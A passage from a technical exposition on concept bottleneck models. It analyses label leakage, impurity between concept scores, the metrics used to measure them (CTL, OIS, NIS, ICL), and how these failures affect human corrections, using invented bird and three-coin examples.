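Rounding a score to yes or no discards any finer information, such as the difference between 0.93 and 0.99. Parisini and colleagues conclude that hard models, which round their scores this way, cannot leak by construction. Their hard models are also trained independently, so the label never influences the encoder. When they measured CTL for such models on several datasets, it did not differ significantly from zero. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also treat the hard model as leakage-free and use it as their baseline.

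Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. They point to their result with random yes/no concepts, where the model's accuracy in telling odd digits from even ones rose from 56% to 78% as the number of concepts grew. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as proof that hard models can pass on information about the label through irrelevant concepts. The paper's own test removes the most important concepts from a trained model and tracks how quickly its accuracy falls, on the assumption that a leaky model will lose accuracy more slowly. But the test compares models with different designs, not hard and soft versions of the same model, so it adds no independent evidence about hard concepts.

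Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. In the random-concept experiment, the comparison network seems to have received the true yes/no values, not an encoder's predictions. If so, Ĉ and C are identical, and both CTL and I(Y;Ĉ|C) are zero. The experiment shows that meaningless concepts can be informative about a label. Mahinpei and colleagues call this leakage because they count any information the concepts' designer did not intend. The narrower definitions treat it as a property of the concept set instead.

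Parisini and colleagues' claim is also too strong if it covers encoders that make mistakes. Suppose an encoder wrongly predicts "no" for "black wings" on 20% of crows and 2% of ravens. The true concept can't separate the two species, but a prediction of "no" now suggests a crow. If the species are equally common, the hard prediction carries about 0.07 bits of information about the species, which counts as leakage under both CTL and the whole-bottleneck measure. A label predictor trained on the rounded predictions could learn to use these mistakes, but an independently trained one could not, because its training data doesn't include them.

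Measurements of leakage also depend on whether they are taken before or after rounding. Almudévar and colleagues tested a model that passes yes/no concepts to its label predictor on MPI3D, an image dataset in which the label is an object's shape. They left the object's horizontal position, which they treat as relevant to the label, out of the concepts. Before rounding, the model's representations removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about this position, compared with 28.1% for a standard concept bottleneck model. But its label accuracy was 24.2%, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. The encoder had kept the extra information, but very little of it reached the label predictor.

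## Impurity, or what a concept score says about other concepts

A concept score is impure when it carries more information about the other concepts on the list than its own concept's true value does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that exaggerates the natural correlation between "bald" and "beard" and predicts a beard because the head has no hair.

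Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all birds have black wings, and that 90% of black-winged birds but only 10% of the others have black tails. Learning a bird's true wing colour reduces the uncertainty about its tail from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so I(C_wings;C_tail) is 0.53 bits. A "black wings" score can carry up to that much information about the tail without being impure. The table compares four possible scores.

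| "Black wings" score | Accuracy on wings | I(Ĉ_wings;C_tail) | I(Ĉ_wings;C_tail&#124;C_wings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.97 for black wings, 0.03 for others | 100% | 0.53 | 0 |
| B: 0.98 or 0.85 for black wings, 0.15 or 0.02 for others, with the higher value if the tail is black | 100% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| C: yes or no, based only on the wings, with random errors | 74% | 0.11 | 0 |
| D: yes or no, based only on the tail, which the encoder misjudges 20% of the time | 74% | 0.28 | 0.10 |

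Score B is impure by the definition given earlier, since it carries 1 bit about the tail where the true wing colour carries 0.53. Score D passes that test with 0.28 bits, although it ignores the wings altogether. The last column shows a stricter test, I(Ĉ_i;C_j|C_i) > 0, which asks whether the score adds anything about the other concept for someone who already knows the first concept's true value. Score D fails this test. The two tests are related as follows:

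I(Ĉ_i;C_j) − I(C_i;C_j) = I(Ĉ_i;C_j|C_i) − I(C_i;C_j|Ĉ_i)

The first term on the right is the information the score adds to the true value, and the second is the information it loses. Score D loses more than three times as much as it adds, so the simpler test does not detect the impurity. If a score always reveals its own concept's true value, as A and B do, it loses nothing and the two tests agree.

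### The Oracle Impurity Score

Mahinpei and colleagues looked for impurity using concepts that were independent of each other, so natural correlation could not explain any they found. They drew three independent random coordinates for each example and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts were whether each coordinate was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They measured how well each score predicted each concept by the AUC, which is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

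In a jointly trained model with three concepts, each score predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999 and the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. A pure score would have predicted the other two with an AUC of 0.5. When the third concept was left off the list, each of the two remaining scores predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. In the terms used here, that information is label leakage, because the third concept was no longer a named concept.

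For correlated concepts, 0.5 is the wrong standard. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, replace it with the AUC that the true concepts achieve. They compute their Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on test images and record each concept's representation.
2. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the true C_j from the learned Ĉ_i. Use 80% of the test images for training and measure the AUC on the rest. With k concepts, the results form a k × k matrix.
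3. Build a second matrix in the same way, but predict each C_j from the true C_i. This is the "oracle" in the name.
4. Subtract the second matrix from the first and combine the differences into one number:

OIS = (2/k) · √( Σ_ij [AUC(Ĉ_i → C_j) − AUC(C_i → C_j)]² )

Each AUC should lie between 0.5 and 1, so no difference exceeds 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1. CUB has 112 concepts, so each matrix requires 12,544 small networks.

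In the bird example, the true wing colour predicts the tail with an AUC of 0.9, and score B predicts it with an AUC of 1. If the tail score is perfect and pure, this difference of 0.1 is the only nonzero difference in the matrix, and with two concepts the OIS is also 0.1. The OIS is 0.28 for score D and 0.33 for score C, which is pure but often wrong. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the OIS rises both when a score contains too much information and when it contains too little. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intend this, and describe the quantity as undesired information that is "encoded, or lacking". A high OIS may therefore reflect inaccurate concept scores rather than impurity.

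One test of the OIS used hand-made scores for 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated concepts. The pure scores were random numbers between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". The impure scores used the same ranges, but each range was cut into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and the score was drawn from the matching slice. Both sets of scores classify every concept correctly, but anyone who knows the slices can work out all five concepts from any one impure score. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones, while four established measures of disentanglement barely changed.

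The OIS therefore detected the difference but understated it. With these correlations, networks that distinguished the slices perfectly would have given an OIS of about 75%. The small networks evidently recovered only part of the information, perhaps because each slice was just 0.003 wide.

### Groups and pairs of scores

The OIS is computed from one score at a time, so it misses information that is available only from several scores combined. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore add a Niche Impurity Score (NIS). For each concept, they set aside its "niche", the group of scores whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, and use a small network to predict the concept from the remaining scores. The NIS is the average AUC of these predictions over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining scores contain no information about the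 concepts, and a value near 1 means that information about each concept is spread widely across the bottleneck.

The NIS does not subtract a baseline for the true concepts, so natural correlation between them can raise it. This is probably why the pure hand-made scores had an NIS of 66% instead of 50%. The impure scores had an NIS of 72%, so the relative difference between pure and impure was much smaller than with the OIS. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both the OIS and the NIS to evaluate concept quality.

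Parisini and colleagues, who consider the OIS too noisy, propose an interconcept leakage score (ICL) based on mutual information:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j) / √(H(Ĉ_i)·H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i;C_j) / √(H(C_i)·H(C_j)))

The score for a whole model is the average over all pairs of different concepts. Dividing by the entropies keeps each term between 0 and 1. If score B is paired with a perfect yes/no tail score, the two share 1 bit, and their entropies are 1.47 bits and 1 bit. The first term is 0.825 and the second is 0.531, so the ICL for the pair is 0.29.

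The ICL compares learned scores with each other, whereas impurity is defined by comparing a learned score with another concept's true value, so the results can differ. For example, if blurred photographs lower both the wing score and the tail score, the two scores become more strongly related and the ICL may rise. But if blur is unrelated to a bird's colours, neither score contains any more information about the other concept than before.

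### Why scores become impure

An encoder usually computes all its concept scores from the same internal features. A feature that responds to dark plumage anywhere on the bird is useful for both "black wings" and "black tail". Unless the encoder learns to separate the two, each score will vary with the other concept. This resembles the geometric mechanism behind label leakage, and it can happen even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data.

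The form of the scores affects how much of this variation remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two models on three independent concepts, one passing on probabilities and the other logits. Both had nearly the same concept and label accuracy, but the logits were noticeably correlated with each other. In another experiment, when they made the encoder smaller, the OIS rose and concept accuracy fell. They conclude that low-capacity models are more prone to impurity. Some of the rise in OIS may reflect the lower accuracy, which also affects the OIS.

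Correlated training data is a second cause. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that a model is less likely to be able to distinguish concepts that are highly correlated. They report promising first results from simple remedies such as changing the weights in the training loss. In the example above, a photograph might show a bird's black tail but not its wings. The best estimate for "black wings" is then 0.9, and training an encoder only to predict concepts accurately pushes it towards that estimate. CUB encourages such guesses because its species-level labels also cover parts of the bird that are out of frame.

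If black wings and black tails always occurred together in the data, the two concepts would have identical labels. An encoder could then base its wing score entirely on the tail, and the score would be accurate and, on that data, pure. The mistake would appear only with a bird that had one feature but not the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a related limitation of the OIS and NIS. Both metrics compare concept predictions with true concepts and ignore which part of the image the encoder used, so in the paper's experiments they failed to distinguish models that relied on the wrong regions from models that relied on them much less.

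Joint training can make impurity useful. Parisini and colleagues, citing Heidemann and colleagues, suggest that impurity provides redundancy, which protects the label prediction when the model predicts some concepts badly. Suppose three scores each contain a separate estimate of wing colour, and each estimate is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a hidden wing or a blurred photograph would probably affect all three estimates.

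Impurity can also compensate for a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose a species is recognisable by having either black wings or a black tail, but not both. No weighted sum of two pure yes/no scores can express this rule. An encoder trained jointly with the label predictor can compute part of the rule itself by adjusting the wing score according to the tail. Parisini and colleagues compared labels that a linear predictor could compute from the true concepts with labels that it could not. Counting label leakage and impurity together, they detected more leakage with the second kind of label for seven of nine combinations of dataset and concept weight.

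Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, nevertheless call leakage between concepts "always undesirable" because it damages the match between the model's concepts and the user's. They accept that well-controlled label leakage can be useful when the concept list is incomplete. The redundancy argument doesn't contradict their objection to leakage between concepts, since it concerns only label accuracy, and an extra signal about the tail doesn't help a user who reads the wing score to learn about the wings.

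### Why removing correlation is not enough

One remedy is to force the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Concept whitening (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) does this inside an image classifier. It decorrelates the outputs of one layer, then rotates them so that examples of each named concept produce the highest values along the dimension assigned to that concept. Each dimension is a grid of values covering the image, whereas the scores discussed so far are single numbers.

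Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from 1 to 6. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4, and the relevant concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned one dimension with each of the first two concepts and left out the third. Most training runs failed to align both dimensions well, so they examined one that succeeded, with an AUC above 0.9 for each concept and reduced correlations between dimensions. They trained a small network to predict each concept from a single dimension. Its accuracy was over 95% for all three concepts, whichever dimension it used, aligned or not.

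For comparison, a network that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time, because each concept applies to about one image in six. Even so, the dimension aligned with "is a 1" clearly contained information about twos and threes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later found a similar problem using the OIS. On their synthetic datasets, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods trained without concept labels, while ordinary concept bottleneck models were the least impure.

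Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons for their result. The usual purity checks reduce each grid to a single number, but the rest of the classifier receives the whole grid and can use everything in it. The small network in the experiment also received the whole grid, which may account for much of the effect.

The other reason is that correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose that one score is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and that a second score is the square of the first. The second is 1 at both extremes and 0 in the middle, so it doesn't tend to rise or fall with the first, and their correlation is zero. Yet the first score completely determines the second, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising mutual information between dimensions instead, if the concepts are believed to be independent.

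Zero correlation between scores is the wrong goal when the concepts themselves are correlated. In the bird example, the true wing and tail colours have a correlation of 0.8, so accurate yes/no scores for them must have the same correlation. A training method that removed this correlation would make at least one score less accurate.

### Impurity in concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues found that as they gave concept accuracy more weight in training, the ICL fell in ordinary concept bottleneck models but rose in concept embedding models, where the label predictor receives a vector for each concept. Training penalises errors only in the probability that mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors, so the vectors can contain anything that helps predict the label, as long as the model can still compute the right probability from them.

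Parisini and colleagues measured impurity in the mixed vectors by averaging I(Ĉ_i;C_j)/H(C_j) over pairs of concepts. They varied the concept weight λ and how often training replaced a predicted probability with its true value to prepare the model for corrections. As these settings increased, each vector became more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. No combination of settings improved concept learning while reducing the information about other concepts. The ICL of the probabilities, by contrast, fell much as it does in ordinary models. They conclude that stronger supervision removes the leaked information from the probabilities and effectively transfers it to the vectors.

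Parisini and colleagues' measure for the vectors doesn't subtract the information that the true concepts share, because estimates of mutual information have different biases for vectors and for single numbers. Without this baseline, some of the increase could come from better concept learning. For example, if the random errors in score C disappeared, its information about the tail would rise from 0.11 to 0.53 bits without any impurity. This problem doesn't arise in their versions of dSprites and 3dshapes, where the concepts are independent and a pure vector would contain no information about other concepts. In CUB, many concepts are correlated, so the measure can't separate impurity from better concept learning.

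## How the three failures relate, with a worked example

We can calculate every quantity exactly in a small task with three coins. Let A, B and Z be independent fair bits, and let the label Y be their majority value. The input X shows all three bits clearly, like a photograph of the coins. The five models below are invented, and their figures follow from the definitions by arithmetic.

In all five models, the score for A is above 0.5 exactly when A is 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. A clean score has only two values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. A score that also encodes a second bit has four. When A is 1, the score is 0.95 if the second bit is 1 and 0.85 if it is 0. When A is 0, the score is 0.15 if the second bit is 1 and 0.05 if it is 0. The label predictors are flexible enough to use all the information in their inputs.

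| Model | Accuracy | Incompleteness, I(Y;X&#124;C) | Label leakage, I(Y;Ĉ&#124;C) | Impurity of A's score | Excess label information in A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean: A, B and Z | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Impure: A, B and Z, with B also in A's score | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 |
| 3. Short: A and B only | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Leaky: A and B only, with Z also in A's score | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 |
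| 5. Residual: A and B, plus a residual channel that carries Z | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Information is measured in bits. The label leakage column counts everything the label predictor reads, including the residual channel. Impurity is how much more A's score reveals about B than the true A does. The last column is I(Ĉ_A;Y) − I(C_A;Y), which here equals the per-concept score CTL because the label has an entropy of 1 bit.

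The short, leaky and residual models have the same incompleteness because they share a concept list. When A and B agree, they determine the majority. When they differ, which happens half the time, the label equals Z, so the list is missing one bit of information about the label, or 0.5 bits on average across all cases. The short model is right whenever A and B agree and half the time when they differ, so its accuracy is 75%.

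### Label leakage requires an incomplete list

In the table, label leakage is never greater than incompleteness. This is true in general, provided that the model computes its representations from the input alone. For someone who already knows X, the representations then add nothing about the label, so I(Y;Ĉ|X,C) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that X and Ĉ jointly hold about Y, given C, in either order:

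I(Y;X,Ĉ|C) = I(Y;X|C) + I(Y;Ĉ|X,C) = I(Y;X|C)

I(Y;X,Ĉ|C) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) + I(Y;X|Ĉ,C)

Both lines describe the same quantity, so

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;X|Ĉ,C) ≤ I(Y;X|C)

The subtracted term is the missing information that the model does not pass on. It is 0.5 bits in the short model and 0 in the leaky one. The bound also covers residual channels, which take the same input, and encoders that add random noise.

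If the concept list is complete, the right-hand side is zero and the bottleneck as a whole cannot leak. If the list is incomplete, the bottleneck can leak but does not have to, as the short model shows. Because of the bound, the fraction that Makonnen and colleagues propose, leakage divided by incompleteness, lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for the short model, 1 for the leaky and residual models, and undefined for a complete list. Estimates from a finite sample can still violate the bound because of estimation error.

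Accuracy can also reveal leakage. A model must be leaking if it reliably exceeds the highest accuracy its true concepts allow, which is 75% here. This supports a claim in Espinosa Zarlenga's conference slides that a model with incomplete concepts can predict accurately only through leakage, at least if "accurately" means above that limit.

The decision trees of Ragkousis and Parbhoo would locate the leaky model's leakage in the half of the examples where A and B differ. There, a split on A's soft score reveals Z and removes one bit of uncertainty. In the impure model, a tree built on the true A, B and Z has no uncertain branches, so splits on soft scores can't reduce uncertainty further.

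The same chain rule gives a completeness score. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the share of the available label information that the concepts hold:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The information-based score is 1 exactly when I(Y;X|C) = 0. Havasi and colleagues object that the accuracy-based score of Yeh and colleagues doesn't guarantee this. The majority task shows how the two scores can differ. The list {A, B} scores 0.5 on both. A alone also scores 0.5 on the accuracy-based version, because guessing that the label equals A is right 75% of the time, and knowing B as well doesn't improve on that. But A alone provides 0.189 bits about the label, so its information-based score is 0.19. Adding B raises that score because it lets a user see which predictions are certain.

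The digit-parity experiment is the extreme case. Its true concepts never vary, so the completeness score is 0 and the bound allows nearly the whole bit of label information to leak.

### One number for two failures

The impure and leaky models differ in what A's score encodes, but the last column is 0.311 bits for both. The true value of A gives 0.189 bits of information about the majority. Adding either B or Z raises this to 0.5 bits, and the increase of 0.311 is the same for both because they play identical roles in the label. A test that uses only A's score, A's true value and the label therefore cannot show whether the extra information came from a named concept or an unnamed one.

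Averaging over concepts doesn't separate the cases either. The average CTL is 0.311 / 3 = 0.10 for the impure model and 0.311 / 2 = 0.16 for the leaky one, but the averages differ only because the leaky model has fewer concepts. A shorter concept list can therefore have a higher average than a longer one even if none of its individual scores is leakier.

The per-concept excess is nevertheless related to both failures. Let C_rest stand for all the named concepts except C_i. Then

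I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y) ≤ I(Ĉ_i;Y|C_i) ≤ I(Ĉ_i;Y,C_rest|C_i) = I(Ĉ_i;C_rest|C_i) + I(Ĉ_i;Y|C)

The first step leaves out any label information that the score loses by misrepresenting its own concept. The second adds the other concepts to the label, which can only increase the information. The chain rule then splits the result into two parts. The first part is the score's information about the other named concepts, which is a form of the stricter impurity test. The second is its information about the label beyond what all the named concepts provide, which is label leakage. The two parts are 1 bit and 0 bits in the impure model, and 0 bits and 0.5 bits in the leaky model, so both totals are above 0.311.

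When the concept list is complete, the label leakage part is zero, so any per-concept excess must come from impurity. The usual 112 concepts for CUB are complete. If a model trained on them has a positive CTL, then, apart from estimation error, its concept scores contain information about other named concepts, although the measure's name suggests that they contain information about the species that the concepts lack.

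The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, because leakage can be spread over several scores without showing in any one of them. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Both animals have both features, but the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the scores. In the majority task, suppose the photographs have a light or dark background at random. A's score could also encode the background, and B's score could also encode whether the background bit matches Z. Neither score alone would give more information about the label than its own concept does, so the per-concept excess would be zero for both. Together the scores reveal Z, so the bottleneck leaks 0.5 bits.

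### Naming the missing concept

Suppose a user of the leaky model gets Z annotated and adds a clean third score for it, leaving A's score unchanged. The list is now complete, so incompleteness falls to zero and the bound forces label leakage to zero as well. But A's four-valued score still reveals Z, and because Z is now a named concept, that information counts as 1 bit of impurity. Conversely, removing B from the impure model's list, together with its score, turns the impurity of A's score into label leakage.

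The same information in the same score can therefore change category when only the concept list changes. The distinction still matters in practice. While Z is unnamed, the information about it in A's score raises accuracy from 75% to 100%. Once Z has its own score, the copy in A's score no longer improves accuracy but still makes A's score harder to interpret. This fits Barbiero and colleagues' more lenient view of label leakage.

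It also means adding concepts is not enough to clean up a model. The encoder also needs retraining, and even then the scores may stay impure.

### The same task in trained models

Mahinpei and colleagues used this same majority label when they looked for impurity among independent concepts. They compared three jointly trained models. The first had all three concepts, the second had only two, and the third had the same two plus an extra unit not assigned to any concept, which could in principle learn the missing one.

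The two-concept model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999. A network given the true values of the same two concepts reached 0.875, which is exactly the theoretical limit for those values. A random positive example and a random negative one tie only if A and B have different values from each other in both examples. This happens a quarter of the time, and each tie counts as half, so the highest possible AUC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The trained model exceeded this limit, so its scores must have leaked information about the missing concept.

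Each of its two scores predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. No single score can do better on an independent concept if it also ranks its own concept perfectly. Such a score puts every example with A = 1 above every example with A = 0, so it can only use Z to order the examples within those two groups. The A score of the leaky model in the table does this perfectly, and its AUC for Z is exactly 0.75. If the trained scores ranked their own concepts nearly as well as the complete-list model's scores did, each of them carried almost all the information about Z.

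Measured against the limit of 0.75, the complete-list model's AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for the other concepts are at least halfway from no information (0.5) to the maximum. This is impurity, because nothing was missing from the list, and it resembles the impure model in the table. As expected, removing a concept from the list made the scores more informative about it.

The extra unit in the remaining model was supposed to work like the residual channel in the table, leaving the named scores clean. It predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it does not consistently align with the concept. The average understates what the unit learned. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the unit is low when the concept is present, and the training loss doesn't determine which end means "yes". If the ±0.4 is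 a standard deviation, many runs must have ended far from 0.5, with the unit tracking the missing concept in either direction. But the unit also sometimes carried information about the two named concepts, and the scores for those concepts were still impure. The clean separation in the table's residual model therefore depends on training, and a spare unit doesn't guarantee it.

### Why complete lists still produce leakage

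In the majority task, impurity has no benefit when the concept list is complete, because the clean model already predicts every label correctly. Even a linear label predictor is enough, since it only has to check whether A + B + Z is above 1.5. With a different label rule, mixing concepts in the encoder can improve label accuracy.

Let the concepts be A and B alone, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the rule from the earlier example of a bird with black wings or a black tail but not both, known as exclusive or (XOR). The list is complete, but clean scores aren't enough for a linear label predictor. With weights w_A and w_B and a threshold t, it would need

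w_A > t, w_B > t, 0 < t and w_A + w_B < t

The first two conditions imply that w_A + w_B is more than 2t. Since t is positive, this contradicts the last condition. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%.

Joint training can solve the problem by adjusting the scores:

| A | B | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
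| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label is 1 exactly when the sum exceeds 1.25, so a linear predictor now gets every example right.

The concept scores are less confident, which raises the concept loss summed over both concepts by about 0.65 per example compared with near-certain scores. The label loss can fall by up to 0.69, which is the loss of a linear predictor that can only assign each label a probability of 0.5. With these scores, the joint training loss is therefore lower whenever the concept weight λ is below about 1.

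Each score now determines both A and B, and hence the label, whereas the true value of either concept alone gives no information about the label. CTL is therefore 1 for both concepts, the highest possible value. Label leakage across the whole bottleneck is zero, as it must be when the concept list is complete. A researcher who saw only the CTL might look for a missing concept, but the remedy is a more flexible label predictor.

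Parisini and colleagues' experiments fit both explanations. Reducing the concept list increased leakage in 14 of 15 classes of model, and using labels too complex for a linear predictor increased it in seven of nine comparisons. The first result is stronger evidence. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the comparisons independent, at least 14 increases in 15 would occur by chance about 0.05% of the time, and at least seven in nine about 9% of the time. The comparisons probably aren't fully independent, since they reuse the same few datasets, so both results are somewhat weaker than these odds suggest.

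Havasi and colleagues also name two causes, but theirs explain why hard models often predict labels less accurately than soft ones. One cause is an insufficient concept set, which is incompleteness. The other is an inflexible concept predictor. Most encoders estimate each concept separately, so they can't express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that is equally likely to have fur or scales. The encoder gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. The hard models that Havasi and colleagues describe draw yes/no values from these probabilities and average the resulting label predictions. Because the concepts are drawn separately, a quarter of the draws give the animal both features and a quarter give it neither, so half of the draws describe an impossible animal. A soft label predictor receives the two scores of 0.5 directly and can learn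 that exactly one of the features is present.

To solve this second problem, they predict the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. Once the model has sampled "fur", it can set the probability of "scales" to zero. For incomplete concept lists, they add a residual channel of unnamed yes/no concepts, called a side-channel.

Havasi and colleagues describe soft models as making up for both problems through leakage. By the whole-bottleneck definition, only the first involves label leakage. If the list is complete, someone who knew the animal's true concepts would learn nothing more about its label from the soft scores, even if those scores help a model that must predict the label without knowing the true concepts. An advantage of soft over hard scores therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks label information, because the soft scores may only be preserving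 the encoder's uncertainty.

### Conflicting definitions

The papers don't always distinguish these relationships. Barbiero and colleagues define task leakage by the condition I(Y;X|C) > 0, which is the formula for incompleteness and doesn't include the learned representations. If Y is the true label and C the true concepts, the short model has 0.5 bits of task leakage, even though it passes on only A and B and loses a quarter of its accuracy as a result. Y can be read more charitably as the model's own prediction, since the paper later defines when a *model* is subject to task leakage. The formula then measures how much the input influences the prediction in ways that the true concepts don't account for. It gives 0 for the short model and 0.5 bits for the leaky and residual ones, which agrees with the table.

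Barbiero and colleagues use "concept leakage" for information about other concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* uses the same term for label-specific information in concept predictions. Only the impure model would have concept leakage in the first sense. In the second sense, the leaky model would have it and, on a strict reading, the impure model would not.

Researchers also disagree about whether a residual channel is part of the bottleneck. Havasi and colleagues use a side-channel to avoid leakage, because it keeps the concept scores clean. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such a channel a direct route for task-relevant information and treats it as a representation shared by all the concepts, which may carry both kinds of leakage. The residual model in the table is leak-free if only its concept scores count. If the channel counts as part of every concept's representation,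 A and B each have an excess of 0.311 bits. Neither side disputes that Z reaches the label predictor.

A measure can also combine the failures even though its description mentions only one. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. It trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted scores, repeats this for every number of concepts, and averages the differences in performance. If the predicted scores give better performance, the paper interprets this as information leaking from the remaining, more strongly correlated concepts, which would be impurity. In the majority task, a classifier given the impure model's scores for A and Z has an accuracy of 100%, compared with 75% from the true values. But the leaky model's scores for A and B produce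 the same gap, even though no named concept remains for the information to come from.

ICL, the measure of leakage between concepts, has the reverse problem. If the scores for A and B both carry Z, as in the two-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues, the scores share 1 bit and each has an entropy of 2 bits, so the ICL is 0.5, even though neither score contains any information about the other's named concept.

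*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both CTL and ICL. It describes CTL as detecting information beyond what "the true concepts capture", which matches the whole-bottleneck definition, but its CTL formula compares each score with only its own concept. Its ICL formula differs from that of Parisini and colleagues by dividing the difference in mutual information by the entropies of the learned scores alone, so ICL values from the two papers are not directly comparable. For the impure wing score and the perfect tail score in the earlier bird example, the 2026 formula gives 0.39 and the original gives 0.29.

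## Effects on human corrections

When a user corrects a concept, the correction replaces its whole score and removes any other information the score contained. Copies of that information elsewhere in the bottleneck stay unchanged. In the cat-and-dog classifier that Havasi and colleagues describe, setting "fur" to 1 is correct for both animals, but it removes the small difference between "fur" and "tail" that the label predictor was using.

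### Corrections in the majority task

The leaky model from the worked example has concepts only for A and B, but its score for A also encodes Z. Suppose A is 1 and B and Z are 0, so the label is 0. The model gives A a score of 0.85, which encodes that A is 1 and Z is 0, and the label predictor outputs the correct label. A user then confirms that A is present, which sets its score to 1. The nearest score from training is 0.95, which encoded that A and Z were both 1. A label predictor that relies on the nearest training score now outputs the wrong label, although the user only confirmed a concept the model had already predicted correctly.

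If the user sets both concepts to their true values on every image, the label predictor no longer receives any information about Z. Accuracy falls from 100% to at most 75%, the highest accuracy possible with this concept list. It could fall further if the label predictor gives erratic outputs for scores of exactly 0 and 1, which did not occur in training.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the difficulty in terms of probability. A correction requires the value that the representation should take when the concept is present. If the representation also depends on something else, no single value is right. In the leaky model, when A is present, the value is 0.95 on half of the images and 0.85 on the other half. Inserting either value also implies a value for Z, which the user never checked.

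The impure model has a named score for each of the three bits, and its score for A also encodes B. Suppose that A and B are both 1, Z is 0, and the encoder wrongly predicts that B is 0. The error affects both B's score and A's score. When the user corrects B's score, A's score stays at 0.85, which still encodes B as 0. The two scores always agreed about B in training, so the training loss did not favor using one over the other. The correction works if the label predictor gets B from B's own score, but has no effect if it gets B from A's score.

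Correcting all three concepts overwrites the outdated copy of B, but it doesn't fix a label predictor that infers B from A's score. Such a predictor treats B as equal to A, so it always predicts that the label equals A. Its predictions are right only 75% of the time, even though the corrected concepts are enough to determine every label.

The residual model keeps Z in a separate channel, so correcting A and B leaves Z intact and accuracy stays at 100%. But if the channel encodes Z incorrectly, the user can't correct it. And if the channel carried the label itself instead of Z, the label predictor could learn not to use A and B, and correcting them would then have no effect.

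Correcting concepts can greatly reduce accuracy even when the concept list is complete. In the exclusive-or example, the jointly trained linear predictor outputs 1 whenever the sum of the concept scores exceeds 1.25. When every score is corrected to its true value, the sum is 0 if neither concept is present, 1 if one is and 2 if both are. The predictor is then right only when neither is present, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

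### Similar accuracy, different responses

Parisini and colleagues measure the damage in trained models by comparing two label predictors of the same design. One belongs to the model under test and the other learned from the true concept values:

S_int = (accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts) − (accuracy of the model after full correction)

The comparison accounts for label predictors that are too simple for the task. The order in which the user corrects the concepts doesn't affect it, because it uses only the result after all of them are correct. The table shows this comparison for the invented models, assuming that their flexible label predictors treat 1 and 0 like the nearest values from training.

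| Model | Before correction | After full correction | Predictor trained on true concepts | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Impure, B read from its own score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Impure, B read from A's score | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Leaky | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Exclusive or, linear predictor | 100% | 25% | 75% | 0.50 |

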